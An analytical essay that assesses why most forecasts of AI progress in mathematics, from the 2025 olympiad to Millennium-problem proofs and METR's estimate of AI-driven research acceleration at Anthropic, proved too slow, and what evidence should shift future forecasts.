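Most published forecasts of AI mathematics predicted slower progress than occurred. The errors had different causes, and only some of them help show whether scaling or new methods matter more.

The clearest mistake about method was in forecasts for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports that traders on prediction markets put the chance of an AI gold medal below 20%, under slightly stricter criteria than those OpenAI met. In June, a month before the result, Tao said that such problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time, and that developers couldn't hire enough people to grade the proofs needed for training. The traders and Tao both seem to have assumed that a model would need expert feedback on every step of its proofs. OpenAI said that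 it used general-purpose reinforcement learning instead.

According to The Decoder, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI recalls a conference where 80% of the mathematicians in the room thought that scaled-up language models could never solve research problems. It is hard to tell whether they were wrong, because Bubeck doesn't give the wording of the question. They were wrong within about two years if they meant any descendant of a language model. But if they meant larger models trained only to predict text, nothing since has proved them wrong, because the models that later solved such problems were also trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Bubeck's company also benefits from the contrast between the forecast and what followed.

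Other forecasters correctly predicted which methods would keep working but underestimated how fast AI would improve. The writer Benjamin Todd scored his own predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In March 2025 he argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent software would all keep delivering gains through 2028, and so far they have. But in August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026.

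Todd gives two reasons. He couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so his forecasts were often halfway between it and the older one. He also thought too much in percentage points. A score of 2% that doubles every six months reaches 32% in two years, while one that gains 2 points every six months reaches only 10%. After the first six months, both are at 4% and look identical.

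Forecasters probably went wrong on the famous open problems mainly by misjudging how hard they were. A survey that Todd cites asked more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new insight.

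By autumn 2026 forecasters knew how fast scores were rising, and OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes proof. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, still gave only a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Tao guessed in October, The New Indian Express reports, that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't come before 2050 and would need both a new kind of AI and new mathematics, but Alpöge announced his proof 35 days later.

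The superforecasters were less dismissive than their 10% suggests. If they had about three months in mind, it corresponds to a chance of about 34% over a full year. One such surprise doesn't discredit them, since events with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten. The number of errors in the same direction does count against the forecasters as a group. That evidence still needs some caution, because people write more about forecasts that failed badly, and a single unexpected speed-up would have made most of these forecasts wrong at once.

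Nobody outside Anthropic can yet check the part of Tao's guess about method, that existing AI wouldn't be enough. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, and if Anthropic trained it in a new way, Tao may have been right. In *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, he had also told Live Science that AI would soon sweep through hundreds or thousands of conjectures, a few of them well known. OpenAI's October release fits that description closely. So he was right about the breadth of the results, though he misjudged how deep the best of them would be.

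Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote after the olympiad result that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. His post, which Willison (2025) quotes, was more specific about the likely obstacles: long contexts, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He also pointed out that research takes months or years, far longer than an olympiad problem. He allowed that developers might solve some or all of these obstacles soon, and for mathematics they appear to have largely done so. According to Mowshowitz, Litt lost an even-odds bet, made in December 2024, that nobody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026.

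### Forecasts that depend on the small print

Some forecasts that look far too slow may turn out to be correct, because the question required more than a proof. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks a panel of experts and superforecasters about AI every month. One question is whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that a solution counts only if the Clay Institute recognises it, which can happen only once at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the result.

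Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027. We can infer almost nothing from that number about what he expected AI to achieve by then, and OpenAI's proof of September 2026 doesn't contradict it. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040.

The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. The timing was nearly right, although another company solved one first. Todd likewise finds that, in general, AI company leaders were the only group that tended to be too optimistic, and that someone who stretched their "six months" to between six and 18 months would have done well.

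The Clay Institute's prize decisions are now harder to forecast. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute hasn't decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work. For Navier–Stokes, Scientific American reports that some experts may regard the use of an outside force as a loophole. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so a proof that Alpöge steered wouldn't count even if a journal published it. In June 2026, the median prediction of its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

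### What current forecasters assume

Toby Ord, who calculated that reinforcement learning compute yields poor returns, expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. He assumes that the gains came mainly from scaling, and reinforcement learning is no longer cheap to scale. His reasoning would fail if researchers found methods that get more from each unit of compute, as forecasters who expect faster progress assume they will.

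The best evidence on that point comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public has to take much of this inside assessment on trust. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main figures. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. It attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's researchers using AI in their work, mainly as an assistant.

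If that is right, plain scaling of training can't explain the latest acceleration, and Anthropic must be finding improvements faster than before. These could just as easily be many small refinements as one new method. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can see a single jump at the Mythos model and no other change in the pace of progress. Someone who also counts unreleased models sees an acceleration instead. So whether progress looks smooth or stepped can depend on which models outsiders see.

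Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports substantial caveats from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and isn't confident in the conclusion.

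METR's rough guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%, because a company whose researchers get more done also has a reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

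If both inputs grow by a factor of 1.9, so does progress. Labour alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.9^0.55, or 1.42, which is 47% of the gain. But if we count compute first, labour accounts for the remaining 63%. Dividing a gain between scale and RLVR raises the same problem, and the formula doesn't determine which order is right. Compute's role still matters for forecasts because, if experiments need a growing supply of chips, a shortage would slow the discovery of new methods too.

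The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed forecasts, expects AI-run research to speed up progress and has changed its dates several times. Its original scenario, *AI 2027*, became well known for its early dates. In December 2025 the group released a new model that included shortages of power, data centres and chips. The new forecast was that an automated coder, a system good enough to replace a company's human programmers, would arrive in May 2031, as 一色 reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*.

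The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was mainly because the length of task AI can complete, as METR measures it, was doubling about every four months rather than the five and a half he had assumed. By August the group had lost some confidence in that measure, because nobody knows what task length an automated coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers.

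METR's assessment surprised even this group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the assessment implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of that by November was less than 4%. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define such a researcher as a system that a company would choose over the world's best human research team.

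Most of the forecasting methods the group tried gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Many of them extend the same recent acceleration, so their agreement is limited evidence that the dates are right. Those dates would all be too early if METR overestimated the acceleration, or if the training methods that AI helps researchers find are used up faster than AI can help find more. In the arrival-rate example, doubling the rate to 0.6 new training methods a year raises the chance of finding at least one within two years from 45% to 70%.

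An expert panel's median forecast combines the views of people who disagree about where gains in reasoning come from, so it doesn't assume any single mechanism. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that FRI's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. In making one such forecast, Mayland, for example, considered how long the problems had been open, how AI was doing on benchmarks, when very powerful AI might arrive, and whether Hassabis was exaggerating. A median of many such judgements is hard to update, because new evidence about the mechanism affects each person's reasoning differently.

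### What should move a forecast

The most informative sign of continued fast progress would be a model that gains a normal year's worth of points without more training compute or longer answers, because that would mean researchers were still finding better methods. Repeating METR's result at another company, with hard-to-check tasks included and research compute counted, would also help. In fields without a verifier, blind reviews by experts would be useful evidence. If reviewers find that a model's legal or historical work is much better soon after its developer changes the training on an existing base model, the change probably gave the model a useful reward for that kind of work.

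A forecast should move towards slower progress if developers keep multiplying their reinforcement learning compute by ten and gain fewer points each time. It should also move that way if Anthropic's speed-up fades with later models or proves to be limited to tasks that a program can check. A shortage of chips or money would help show where the gains came from. They came mostly from scaling if progress in scores then slows in proportion to compute, and mostly from new methods if it hardly slows.

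Another famous proof should change a forecast only to the extent that it is surprising, and some people have probably changed theirs too much already. Mowshowitz reports that within a week of the Riemann proof, a prediction market's odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. By Bayes' rule, that rise makes sense only if the Riemann proof was at least 19 times as likely in a world where someone settles P versus NP by then as in one where nobody does. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction. Any proof that P differs from NP would have to get past several proved barriers, while none of the famous proofs of 2026 had to get past any.
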